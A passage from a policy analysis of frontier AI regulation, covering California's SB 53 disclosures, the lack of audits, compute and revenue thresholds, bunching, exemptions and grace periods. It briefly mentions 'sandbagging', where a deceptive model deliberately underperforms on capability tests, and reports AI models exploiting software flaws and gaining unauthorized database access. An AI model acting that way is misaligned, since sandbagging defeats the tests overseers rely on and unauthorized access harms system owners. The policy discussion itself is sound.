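Qi also assumes that better models are always safer and that quality is a single number the regulator can observe, which leaves no unmeasured work for a rule to displace. The earlier example has two kinds of safety work, so displacement can occur. Suppose the government makes the developer in that example pay for half of the harm it causes. This rewards all safety work in proportion to the harm it prevents, including work that no inspector could measure. The table shows the harm prevented, which is 16 with no policy.

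| Case | Required testing only | Charge for harm only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (g = 0.5) | 15 | 20.7 | 19.5 |
| Complements (g = −0.5) | 21 | 24.7 | 25.5 |

Combining a testing requirement with a charge for harm is best when the two kinds of safety work are complements. When they are substitutes, adding the testing requirement makes the charge less effective. But charging for harm is possible only if somebody can trace the harm to the developer and the developer can pay. A catastrophe could cost far more than the company is worth, so a required standard may be the only one of the two policies that works for the worst risks.

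Qi also describes how one partial rule, a compulsory wait between finishing a model and releasing it, can make models less safe. If developers can't change a model during the wait, they declare it finished earlier to keep their place in the race. With a wait of 0.19, both firms stop development at 0.19 and release at 0.38, the same date as before, but their models are worse and less safe. The effect disappears if developers can keep improving their models during the wait. A law that imposes a review period could avoid the problem by allowing safety fixes during the review.

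### What California's disclosures contain

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, regulates what developers publish and report but lets them choose their own level of safety.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind the law. Companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. Government bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' claims. The disclosures should also give legislators better evidence for later rules.

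Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that a large developer's framework must cover internal governance and plans for responding to incidents, as well as testing and security. The developer must review the framework every year. Its report on a new model must also describe what the model can do. A hospital or a journalist can therefore compare what two large developers claim to do about the same danger.

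The comparison may be difficult because the law sets no common standard for the documents' contents. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* notes that large developers must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. A developer that used no outside evaluators could meet this requirement by saying so.

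The public can see much less about incidents. Developers report them to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and those reports are exempt from public-records laws, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The office won't publish anonymized summaries until 2027, so at the end of 2026 outsiders can't tell from official records how many incidents developers reported in the law's first year, or how serious they were. Members of the public can also report catastrophic risk incidents to the office, according to CalMatters (2025).

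Some evidence suggests that the state laws have affected what companies publish. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the requirements of California, New York and Illinois, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The document can't show whether OpenAI also changed its safety work, because the company could have written down what it was already doing.

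### Who checks the claims

A large developer that departs from its framework breaks the law, but the state can't act until it learns of the violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to detect violations, so the Attorney General has to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and his own suspicions. The group opposes using SB 53 as the national standard, so it has a reason to emphasize the law's gaps, but the law's text clearly contains no audit requirement.

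Without audits, employees become one of the state's main sources of information. Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed which employees qualify for whistleblower protection, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An engineer who knows that a company skipped a promised test may stay silent if the law doesn't protect them.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) finds that SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep validating their models or to monitor them for drift, meaning changes in behaviour over time. A report that is accurate at release could be wrong six months later, so checking it once would not be enough. The analysis rates the volume of disclosure as strong, but notes that nobody has to check whether readers understand it.

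Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill with a section on outside audits. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, left audits out of SB 53 but predicted in February 2026 that they could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In September, Newsom himself signed two laws that partly bring them back. SB 813 creates a framework for independent audits, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, as CBS News reports in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. These laws should make it easier to find a competent auditor if California later requires frontier developers to hire one.

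Singer and colleagues recommend that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They note that AI models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident could let a break-in that hurts nobody go unreported. A broader definition would give the state earlier warning, but officials would have more reports to sort through.

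They also recommend that California respond to the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems fully automate AI research and may advance very quickly. Reports after the fact would be of limited use if models improved faster than officials could read about them. Eight days after the report came out, Newsom proposed a cap on recursive self-improvement, along with baseline safety standards, compulsory outside oversight and emergency shutdown powers, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Of these measures, the cap most directly addresses speed, the main problem in Gan's model, but its effect would depend on whether it bound every leading developer.

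### Can disclosure make people too confident?

A published framework can mislead even if everything in it is true. Suppose half of all developers are careful. Every careful developer publishes a framework voluntarily, but only 40% of careless ones do. A customer who sees a framework can then infer a 71% chance that its developer is careful.

If a law requires every developer to publish a framework, publishing one no longer distinguishes careful developers from careless ones, and the chance that a developer is careful returns to 50%. A customer who still puts the chance at 71% is too trusting. Customers also can no longer identify some careless developers by their failure to publish.

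The loss matters less if the frameworks differ in content. A careless developer may find it hard to describe tests it has never run, or may not want to risk a fine for describing them falsely. But if companies can satisfy the law with vague language, the frameworks may look much the same. This is a reason to require specific claims, such as which tests a developer ran and what result would make it delay a release.

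A compulsory framework also has benefits that don't depend on what customers believe. Because a large developer must publish changes to its framework, outsiders can see when it weakens a promise. Incident reports can help the state respond to a danger even if no customer reads them. These benefits are modest, but writing a framework and reporting incidents should also cost much less than delaying a model or meeting a demanding safety floor.

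False reassurance does damage only when it leads somebody to take less care. For example, a hospital might stop running its own tests of a chatbot because the model maker has published a framework. Evidence of such behaviour would be a serious objection to SB 53. Without such evidence, the stronger objection is that the law requires too little. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that Newsom has said the law "does a little, not enough".

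Reason Foundation defends the law's narrowness, arguing that it lets rules develop around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. That defence depends on the state learning about the risks in time. For now, the incident reports may be more useful for this than the frameworks because they describe events rather than intentions, but the public can't judge them until the 2027 summaries. California has no regular way to check whether large developers follow their frameworks, and it will have collected them for two years before the audits that Illinois requires begin in 2028. Those audits should give a better test of whether developers mostly do what they have published, and so whether customers had good reason to rely on it.

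## Where the threshold falls and how developers respond to it

California requires safety frameworks only from developers that have crossed two thresholds, one for training compute and one for revenue. A threshold can miss a dangerous developer or burden a harmless one, and it gives developers a reason to stay just below it. The ideal measure would track danger closely, be known before the danger arises and be hard to manipulate, but no available measure does all three.

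### Four measures

| Measure | Dangerous cases it misses | Harmless cases it catches | When it is known | Ways to stay below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Smaller models that learned from larger ones or get more time to think | Large models that turn out to be safe | Before training | Use methods that need less training compute |
| Revenue | Well-funded laboratories with few customers | Large firms whose models pose little risk | After the year ends | Delay sales or give the model away |
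| Tested capability | Dangers the tests do not reveal | Models with abilities that few people could misuse in practice | During or after training | Avoid testing, or make the model do badly |
| The company's AI spending | Firms that copy the leaders cheaply | Big spenders with weak models | From the annual budget | Spread the spending over several firms |

The argument for setting thresholds by training compute is that more compute usually lowers a model's prediction error, lower error usually brings more capabilities, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) accept that these correlations are all loose, which makes compute a very crude measure of risk. They still prefer it as a first filter for practical reasons. Developers have to plan large training runs in advance, so they know roughly how much compute they will use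 before there is a model to test. The company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing how the model works. Heim and Koessler also estimate that renting the chips at 2024 prices costs about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run and $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run, so either threshold leaves out students and most start-ups.

The filter would only identify which models deserve a closer look. Tests would then determine which safety measures each model needs, and its developer could drop any precautions that turned out to be unnecessary.

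Revenue tracks how widely a model is used more closely than how dangerous it is. A revenue threshold therefore suits harms that grow with use, such as bad advice, and it spares firms that can't afford to comply. But California counts revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a new developer could release a dangerous model in January and sell it for the rest of the year before its revenue moved it into the higher tier.

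Tested capability is the measure closest to what legislators care about. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked whether a law should be based on a system's actual risks, regardless of cost and compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece published shortly after the veto, replies that somebody would have to run expensive tests on every new model, including thousands that obviously pose no such risk, and that start-ups would suffer most.

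Tests are also unreliable as a legal trigger. Small changes in a question's wording can change a model's answer, and it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. Heim and Koessler warn of "sandbagging", in which a company makes its model do badly on a test or a deceptive model deliberately does badly. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that a developer has less reason to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings the developer under the law.

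Using the two measures in sequence reduces this last problem. If a compute threshold makes testing compulsory and the results determine which requirements apply next, a developer can't avoid those requirements by refusing to test. It can still put little effort into the tests, which is the problem of unmeasurable work described in the previous section.

Some researchers favour a hybrid measure called effective compute, which adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms. For example, if matching a new model's performance with GPT-4's methods would have taken four times the compute used to train GPT-4, the new model's effective compute would be four times GPT-4's. Heim and Koessler advise against using the measure in law for now. People disagree about which performance test to use and when to apply it, and an outsider would need confidential information to check the figure.

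### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage mainly on the firm rather than the model. Their sample text covers any firm that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

Their proposal combines a trigger based on the company with duties that cover the company's activities as a whole, including those that have little to do with any particular model. A legislature could adopt either part alone. For example, a developer might let a foreign government steal the design of a powerful new training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security systems. A rule about the properties of released models would not address either failure.

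Company-wide duties also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models, so requiring a full report after every small change makes little sense. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found, and file an extra report before a decision that seriously raises the risk.

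The spending trigger should also need updating less often, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do. But $1 billion is high compared with the cost of a single model. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a firm could pay for the chips for 14 training runs of 10^26 FLOP before reaching it. The real number would be lower, because staff and experiments would use up much of the budget. Even so, a firm could train a model above California's compute threshold while spending well under $1 billion.

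A company could try to avoid the rule by dividing its research among several firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already treat related firms as one under banking, labour and bankruptcy law. There are also so few frontier developers that a sudden division would be obvious.

They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities might spread to many firms behind the frontier. A rule for the largest companies would then still be needed but would not be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for the rest. They recommend, among other things, investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure from misuse of AI. Company-wide regulation therefore works best against dangers that appear first at the frontier, and worst against a known danger that has become cheap to reproduce.

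Existing laws already mix the approaches. California's framework duty covers a developer's security and its internal use of models, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act adds the firm's AI spending to the trigger. Both apply only to developers that have crossed the compute threshold, so both share that threshold's weaknesses.

### What counts as training compute

How much compute counts toward a threshold depends on what the law includes. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, in which the model learns from a large body of general data. It uses another 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, 1 × 10^25 to generate artificial training data, and 0.5 × 10^25 on a version it abandons.

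| What the law counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 0.80 × 10^26 | No |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 0.95 × 10^26 | No |
| Also artificial data | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Also abandoned work | 1.10 × 10^26 | Yes |

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because later training typically used only about 1% as much. That reason has since weakened. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that later training used 10 to 20% of total training compute, and many observers expected the share to grow. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that the EU AI Act's recitals also count compute used to generate synthetic data.

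Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* for counting nearly all the cost and compute that go into developing a model, including abandoned versions, because developers would otherwise move work into whatever category the law leaves out. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose reported direct cost of less than $6 million left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from which V3 had learned.

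One proposal would exempt from the threshold any work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Otherwise, a developer just below the threshold would have a reason to skip that work. Because much safety training also makes a model more useful, the proposal would require developers to justify each exemption in an itemized report that an auditor could check.

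Casper and colleagues also recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, with either one enough to trigger the rules. With only one threshold, a developer could stay under a cost limit by using machine-generated data, which takes a lot of compute but costs little, or under a compute limit by paying people to write data, which costs a lot but uses no compute. The final version of SB 1047 instead required a new model to exceed both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training costs. Requiring both protects small developers better, but it lets any developer avoid the rules by staying under either one.

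### Getting more from less training

Some methods reduce the training compute a model needs without making it less capable. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much compute several of them save.

In distillation, a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one. One suggestion is that regulators allow for a reduction in training compute of up to a factor of ten from this and related ways of reusing models. A distilled model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP might then match an ordinary one trained with nearly 10^26. Model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model instead of training a new one from scratch, cuts compute by 20% to 76%. A 76% cut would reduce a model's training compute from 2 × 10^26 FLOP to 4.8 × 10^25.

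Developers can make larger reductions in training compute by using more inference compute, the computing done each time somebody uses a model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of inference compute can usually replace about 99% of the training compute. In mathematics and coding, even larger increases can replace more. These are rough figures from experiments designed for other purposes, and the reductions have limits.

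OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, shortly before California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that relied on a compute threshold. The model made it hard to ignore that training compute is an imperfect measure of capability. It worked through a problem before answering, and did better on many tasks when it had longer to think. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini, a smaller version almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding.

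Counting inference compute toward a threshold would be awkward because the amount depends on how customers use the model. The developer can't know before release that somebody will run it for a week on one problem. The cost of inference gives some protection, since a method that needs 1,000 times the compute for each answer is expensive to offer to millions of people, but it protects less against somebody who needs only one dangerous answer.

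Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds are hard to evade because a developer that trains with less compute usually gets a less capable and less dangerous model. This is true if the methods stay the same, but the argument is weaker when a developer can switch to methods that need less training compute. Those methods also save money, so developers will use them even if they have no interest in avoiding the law.

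### How a fixed compute threshold ages

Better algorithms steadily lower the compute needed for a given capability. If the yearly improvement is a factor of g, the time before a capability needs only a tenth as much compute is

t = log 10 / log g

The table starts with a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today.

| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until it needs only 10^25 |
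|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.5 years |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |

The first row is close to the older research estimate cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. The other rows assume faster progress. A developer could build a model with this capability below the American threshold almost at once, but the EU's lower threshold would still cover it for another one to two and a half years.

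Chips also become cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. Combined with a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, that would cut the chip cost of a capability from $70 million to about $4 million in two years. Many more developers could then afford it, including some that regulators weren't monitoring.

The largest training runs keep growing, so the same threshold can also cover too many models. Heim and Koessler put the growth at about fourfold a year. In July 2024, they found one model available in the EU that was officially reported to exceed 10^25 FLOP, and estimates suggested a few others. At the end of December, Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models that appeared to be above 10^25, and none known to be above 10^26. If the largest run was just below 10^26 at the end of 2024 and growth continued at the same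 rate, the largest at the end of 2026 would be about 1.6 × 10^27. This extrapolation suggests that a threshold designed to catch only future models now catches models well behind the leaders.

The two trends don't cancel out, because a fixed threshold can cover many harmless models from ordinary developers and still miss a dangerous one from a developer with better methods. A higher threshold would cover fewer harmless models but would also miss more of the dangerous ones.

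### Staying just below a revenue threshold

Bunching is the clustering of firms or models just below a threshold. Suppose that crossing $500 million in revenue brings duties costing $10 million a year, and that a firm makes a 20% profit on revenue before those costs. Just below the threshold, its profit is about $100 million. At $520 million in revenue, its profit is $104 million before compliance costs and $94 million after them. Crossing the threshold raises its profit only if revenue exceeds $550 million.

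Crossing the threshold increases a firm's profit only if its revenue exceeds T + C/m, where T is the threshold, C is the yearly cost of the duties and m is the profit margin. If T is $500 million and C/m is $50 million, a firm that could sell between $500 million and $550 million worth of services makes more profit by turning some customers away. It could also ask customers to pay in January instead of December, since California counts revenue by calendar year. Moving sales to a subsidiary would not help, because the law adds up the revenue of affiliates.

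The $10 million is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If compliance costs $1 million, a firm prefers to stay small only if growing would bring its revenue to less than $505 million. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* describes an official Californian estimate for a lighter duty, the risk assessments under the state's privacy law. They would take each firm 120 hours in the first year at an average of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. At a 20% margin, that cost would discourage a firm from growing only if its revenue would end up less than about $34,000 above the threshold. A frontier safety framework with outside audits must cost far more than a privacy assessment, but the comparison shows that a cheap duty would cause little bunching.

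Fast growth makes bunching less likely too. A firm growing by 50% a year passes from $500 million to $550 million in about three months. If it held its revenue at $500 million for a year, its profit would be $100 million, compared with $140 million after compliance costs if it grew to $750 million. The developer in the earlier example, whose revenue rose from $300 million to $600 million in a year, would skip the range. Bunching is more plausible for a developer that has stopped growing or whose extra sales bring in little profit.

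Compute thresholds can cause bunching as well. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP could trim it to stay just under a 10^26 threshold. With frontier compute growing fourfold a year, that would put it about 25 days behind the trend. A developer planning 2.5 × 10^26 would fall eight months behind by doing the same, so it would probably accept the rules. Trimming a run slightly would also make the model slightly less capable, and so perhaps slightly less dangerous, whereas turning away customers does not make the underlying model safer.

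### France's 50-employee rules

French labour law provides much better evidence of bunching than AI does, because thousands of firms grow past the same threshold. A firm with 50 or more workers must create a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what these rules cost.

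Their method relies on the fact that, without a threshold, the number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, following a power law. In France, there were unusually many firms just below 50 workers and unusually few just above. Beyond that range, the smooth pattern resumed at a lower level. The researchers built a model in which more able managers run larger firms, then found the regulatory cost that would produce these departures from the power law.

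A fixed cost leads firms near the threshold to stay small to avoid it, which leaves many firms just below the threshold and few just above, but it doesn't make much larger firms shrink. A cost per worker makes every firm above the threshold smaller. Garicano and colleagues found that the cost per worker mattered more and was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

The estimated welfare cost of the rules was 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. The rules reduce the demand for workers, and if pay can't fall enough to offset this, some people lose their jobs. Workers were the main losers, and large firms lost to a lesser extent. Small firms gained because they could hire at lower wages without following the rules.

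The model counts the rules only as a cost of employing people and leaves out any benefit workers get from a safety committee. The 3.4% is therefore a cost before any benefits are subtracted, and doesn't show that the rules did more harm than good.

How a threshold affects frontier AI developers depends on the duty it triggers. Writing a framework and paying for an annual audit are mostly fixed costs, so they should distort decisions near the threshold and have little effect on a developer ten times that size. A duty to spend a fixed share of computing power on safety would be closer to the French rules, because its cost would grow with the developer. The French percentages don't apply to frontier AI, because most of that loss came through the labour market, and a law that binds a handful of AI developers has no comparable effect on a country's wages.

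### Why exempting small firms can be a mistake

The usual argument for exempting small firms is that they have fewer sales over which to spread the fixed costs of compliance. *Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (Singla, 2023) supports this argument with evidence from American regulations from 1970 to 2018, finding that higher regulatory costs were associated with lower sales and profits for small firms but higher sales and profits for large ones. A rule that covers all firms may therefore strengthen the large companies it was meant to restrain.

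*Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) shows why this argument doesn't settle where an exemption should end. Exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of the harm, because nobody makes them reduce it and because business moves to them. They may also be too poor to pay for the damage they do and have less of a reputation to lose, so the threat of fines or lawsuits deters them less. Kaplow cites evidence that American industry shifted towards small new plants, which inspectors rarely visited, and that this contributed to worse air quality. He also cites one study in which companies stayed small to avoid stricter financial reporting, and another in which such companies' reports were worse than those of moderately larger firms.

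In Kaplow's model, firms differ in how productive they are and choose how much to produce. Regulation reduces the harm from each unit but imposes a fixed cost and a cost per unit. Firms are exempt if their output is at or below a threshold. The most productive firms produce more than the threshold and comply, the least productive would stay below it anyway, and those in between produce exactly the threshold amount.

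When a firm in this middle group shrinks to become exempt, it makes fewer units, but each one does more harm. Suppose a regulated firm makes 100 units, and each unit causes harm of 2 under regulation and 5 without it. Shrinking to an exemption limit of 30 units cuts the firm's total harm from 200 to 150, while shrinking to a limit of 60 raises it to 300. At a limit of 40, harm stays the same. Staying small to avoid a rule can therefore be good for society, and Kaplow shows that a threshold can raise welfare even if every firm stays below it.

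More surprisingly, a higher compliance cost does not necessarily mean that a rule should apply to fewer firms. Suppose a firm is undecided between producing 100 units under regulation and shrinking to qualify for the exemption at 60. It earns 55 under regulation, before paying 15 to comply, and 40 if it shrinks. A slightly higher exemption tips it into shrinking. Society then saves 15 in compliance costs but loses 15 in profit, so the net effect is the extra harm, about 100.

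If compliance cost 30 instead, this firm would already have shrunk. A more productive firm would be undecided, and it would give up 30 in profit to save 30 in compliance costs, so the two would again cancel. Compliance costs still affect the best exemption indirectly, because they change which firm is undecided and how much it produces, but these effects can make the best exemption larger or smaller. A legislator who counts the saved compliance costs but not the lost business will overestimate the benefit of exemptions.

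Two of Kaplow's assumptions fit frontier AI poorly. The first is that customers can always buy elsewhere at the same price, so they lose nothing when a firm shrinks. Users of a particular AI model might lose a lot. The second is that harm rises in proportion to output, which is reasonable for pollution or bad advice but not for a catastrophe that needs only one user. A developer that cut its revenue from $540 million to $499 million would escape California's framework duty without changing its most dangerous model. Shrinking would then do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but the duty would no longer apply, so Kaplow's reasoning supports exemptions based on compute more than those based on revenue.

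### Exemptions for open models

An open model is one whose weights anyone can download. Lawmakers have to decide whether to exempt the developer that releases it, and how to treat others who build on it.

The EU AI Act excuses developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. That limit is sensible. The exemption makes sense because publishing a model already gives outsiders much of the information that documentation is meant to provide, and small projects may have nobody to prepare the paperwork, but neither reason applies to safety testing. A developer can't recall weights once people have copied them, and users can retrain the model to weaken its safeguards, so testing before release matters more for an open model than for one the developer can still change or withdraw.

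The American state laws set their tiers by compute and revenue, not by how a developer releases its models. A revenue threshold still favours independent developers that give their models away, because they may earn little from even a very capable model. Large technology companies that release open models do not get this advantage, because revenue from their other businesses counts towards the threshold.

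The question of which compute to count also arises when a developer builds on an open model. If a small firm retrains a model that someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, counting all the compute used to develop the model could make the firm a frontier developer. Casper and colleagues would ignore the compute behind open resources that a developer obtains free from others, because it is often impossible to trace and everyone else has access to the same starting point.

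Exempting the compute spent on published models creates a loophole. A developer could spend 9 × 10^25 FLOP on a model, publish it, and then add another 2 × 10^25 in private. The total would be 1.1 × 10^26, but only the 2 × 10^25 would count. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators could count anything the same developer had released in, for example, the previous six months, and treat firms in a formal partnership as one developer. A developer could still use the loophole by waiting longer, but it would then be building on an old model.

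Under SB 1047, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model. This spared firms making small changes, but it could miss fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards, because removing them takes far less computing than teaching a model new skills.

### Who moves the threshold, and in which direction

Legislators can set a fixed threshold to be revised later, or write a formula that updates it automatically. The EU chose a fixed number and requires the Commission to amend it when technological progress makes that necessary. In California, officials can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, while New York's law lets regulators make implementing rules directly, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let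 officials raise its thresholds but not lower them.

Heim and Koessler describe good reasons for moving a threshold in either direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they make smaller training runs dangerous. But regulators initially cover many models because they don't know which are safe, so they can raise the threshold as they learn that some are harmless. Better defences against cyberattacks or epidemics would also justify raising it. Cheaper chips let more developers afford a training run of a given size without making that run more dangerous, so raising the threshold for that reason saves administrative work but means accepting more risk.

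A formula could set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used for the largest existing model, which would keep regulators focused on the frontier without new legislation. But if the compute used in the largest runs grows fourfold a year, the threshold rises 16-fold in two years. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls to a ninth over the same period. A capability that initially required exactly the threshold amount of compute would then need only 1/144 of the new threshold.

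Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time therefore depends on its purpose. A rule meant to discover new dangers should follow the frontier upwards, since unfamiliar abilities are most likely to appear there. A rule meant to contain a known danger, such as help with biological weapons, should extend to smaller models as they gain that ability, until defences improve or there are too many developers to manage. A single threshold can't serve both aims for long, so a law with both needs two thresholds, or a power like the Commission's to designate smaller models individually.

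How quickly a threshold is revised matters as much as whether it is raised or lowered. Heim and Koessler recommend checking whether a threshold needs changing at least every couple of months, and Casper and colleagues suggest updating it quarterly or twice a year. If California's yearly review and the bill that must follow it take two years, the compute needed for a given capability will have fallen to a ninth of its original level at the threefold annual rate, or to a thirty-sixth at the sixfold rate, before the new threshold takes effect.

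## Grace periods, exemptions for existing models and postponement

Legislators also delay rules on purpose. A grace period is the time between a rule's adoption and the date it becomes binding. Grandfathering exempts products or firms that existed before the rule took effect, either temporarily or permanently. Both can make a new rule workable, but they also reward developers for releasing models early, because a model released the day before the cut-off may escape duties it would have faced a day later.

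### What the extra time is worth

Delaying a law's duties gives experts time to agree on how to run the tests it requires, and gives regulators and companies time to train staff. Shortly before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began, the European Commission acknowledged in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that outside evaluation was still a developing field and that evaluators' methods might at first be inconsistent. Delay also makes compliance cheaper, because a developer that knows a documentation rule is coming can keep records during its next training run instead of reconstructing them afterwards.

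Suppose a rule would prevent 3 units of harm a month. Complying costs 30 units today but would cost 10 in six months, once standards exist, and stay at 10 after that. A six-month grace period saves 20 units and allows 18 units of harm, for a net gain of 2. A two-year period saves the same 20 but allows 72 units of harm. If the announcement also leads developers to rush out models that do an extra 5 units of harm, even the six-month period allows 23 units of harm, which is more than the 20 it saves.

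The best length for a grace period depends on the duty. Training enough auditors may take years, while a developer can probably set up incident reporting in weeks. A single start date for both duties is likely to be too early for audits or later than necessary for incident reporting.

### Acting early to escape a rule

Some of the best evidence on early action comes from US protection of the red-cockaded woodpecker. The Endangered Species Act makes it illegal to kill the bird or damage its habitat, but this restricts logging only where the birds live. They usually nest in pines more than 70 years old. A landowner whose maturing pines have no woodpeckers can legally cut the trees today, but may lose that right if the birds move in. Guidelines from 1985 required private owners to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony, and leaving 200 acres uncut could cost the owner $30,000 to $200,000 in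 timber.

In simplified form, an owner gains by cutting early if

p × L > K

where p is the chance that birds will arrive before the planned harvest, L is the loss if they do, and K is the cost of cutting early. If L is $100,000 and K is $5,000, any chance above 5% is enough. K is often small because, for timber alone, the most profitable age to cut these pines is only 30 to 35 years.

Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, tested this reasoning using data from 1984 to 1990 on 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina. They estimated that owners had a 44.1% chance of cutting a 50-year-old stand with no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9% chance with 171. The effect was similar for colonies within 10 miles. For colonies within five miles, it was also positive but not statistically significant.

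Lueck and Michael estimate that early cutting in the Sandhills, the part of the state with the most woodpeckers, removed enough forest for 21 to 67 colonies, compared with the 371 colonies living there in 1990. But the Act also stopped owners who already had woodpeckers from cutting their trees. The data can't show which effect was larger, so it is unclear whether the law backfired.

Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* also found that owners near woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut their trees. However, Lueck and Michael's 2004 draft, *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, reports little sign of early cutting in data from the 1990s. By then the government had roughly halved the required acreage and begun promising no further limits to owners who protected their existing birds. The timing suggests that people have less reason to act early when a rule costs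 them less and is more predictable, although other changes could explain the drop.

These landowners were responding to the chance that a rule might apply to them, not to a fixed date. The 1999 rush to drain wetlands in North Carolina is a closer parallel to a grace period. After the state proposed stricter rules, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual yearly amount in a few months, according to a newspaper report cited by Lueck and Michael. When a date is announced, p is close to 1 and everyone knows how long they have.

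For an AI developer, acting early means releasing a model before the cut-off, and K is what the developer loses by releasing it less finished. A developer planning a release six months after the cut-off would have to skip a lot of work to release before it, but one planning a release three weeks after might only have to skip the final safety tests. Any rush should therefore involve models that are nearly ready, and the safety tests may be the easiest work to cut.

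OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the EU's cut-off for existing models. The company could have qualified for the exemption by releasing the model only a week earlier, which suggests that it did not value the exemption highly. One release is weak evidence about the whole industry. A better test would compare the number of models released just before and just after the cut-off, both in the EU and elsewhere, because competition could also cause a rise in July releases.

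### Keeping old products in use

Exempting existing products can also keep them in use for longer. When Congress tightened pollution rules for new power plants in 1977, it exempted existing ones. Hsu (2006) describes two reasons given at the time: sudden changes upset the plans of owners who had invested under the old rules, and installing pollution controls during construction is cheaper than adding them later. Both are reasonable, but neither accounts for how the exemption affects an owner's decision to replace an old plant.

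The same thing happens with cars. Suppose an old car needs a $1,400 repair and would be worth $1,500 repaired or $200 as scrap. The repair would add only $1,300 to its value, so the owner scraps it. Now suppose an emissions rule makes new cars more expensive, some buyers turn to used ones, and the repaired car would be worth $1,700. The repair would then add $1,500, so the owner pays for it, and a car with the old emissions stays on the road.

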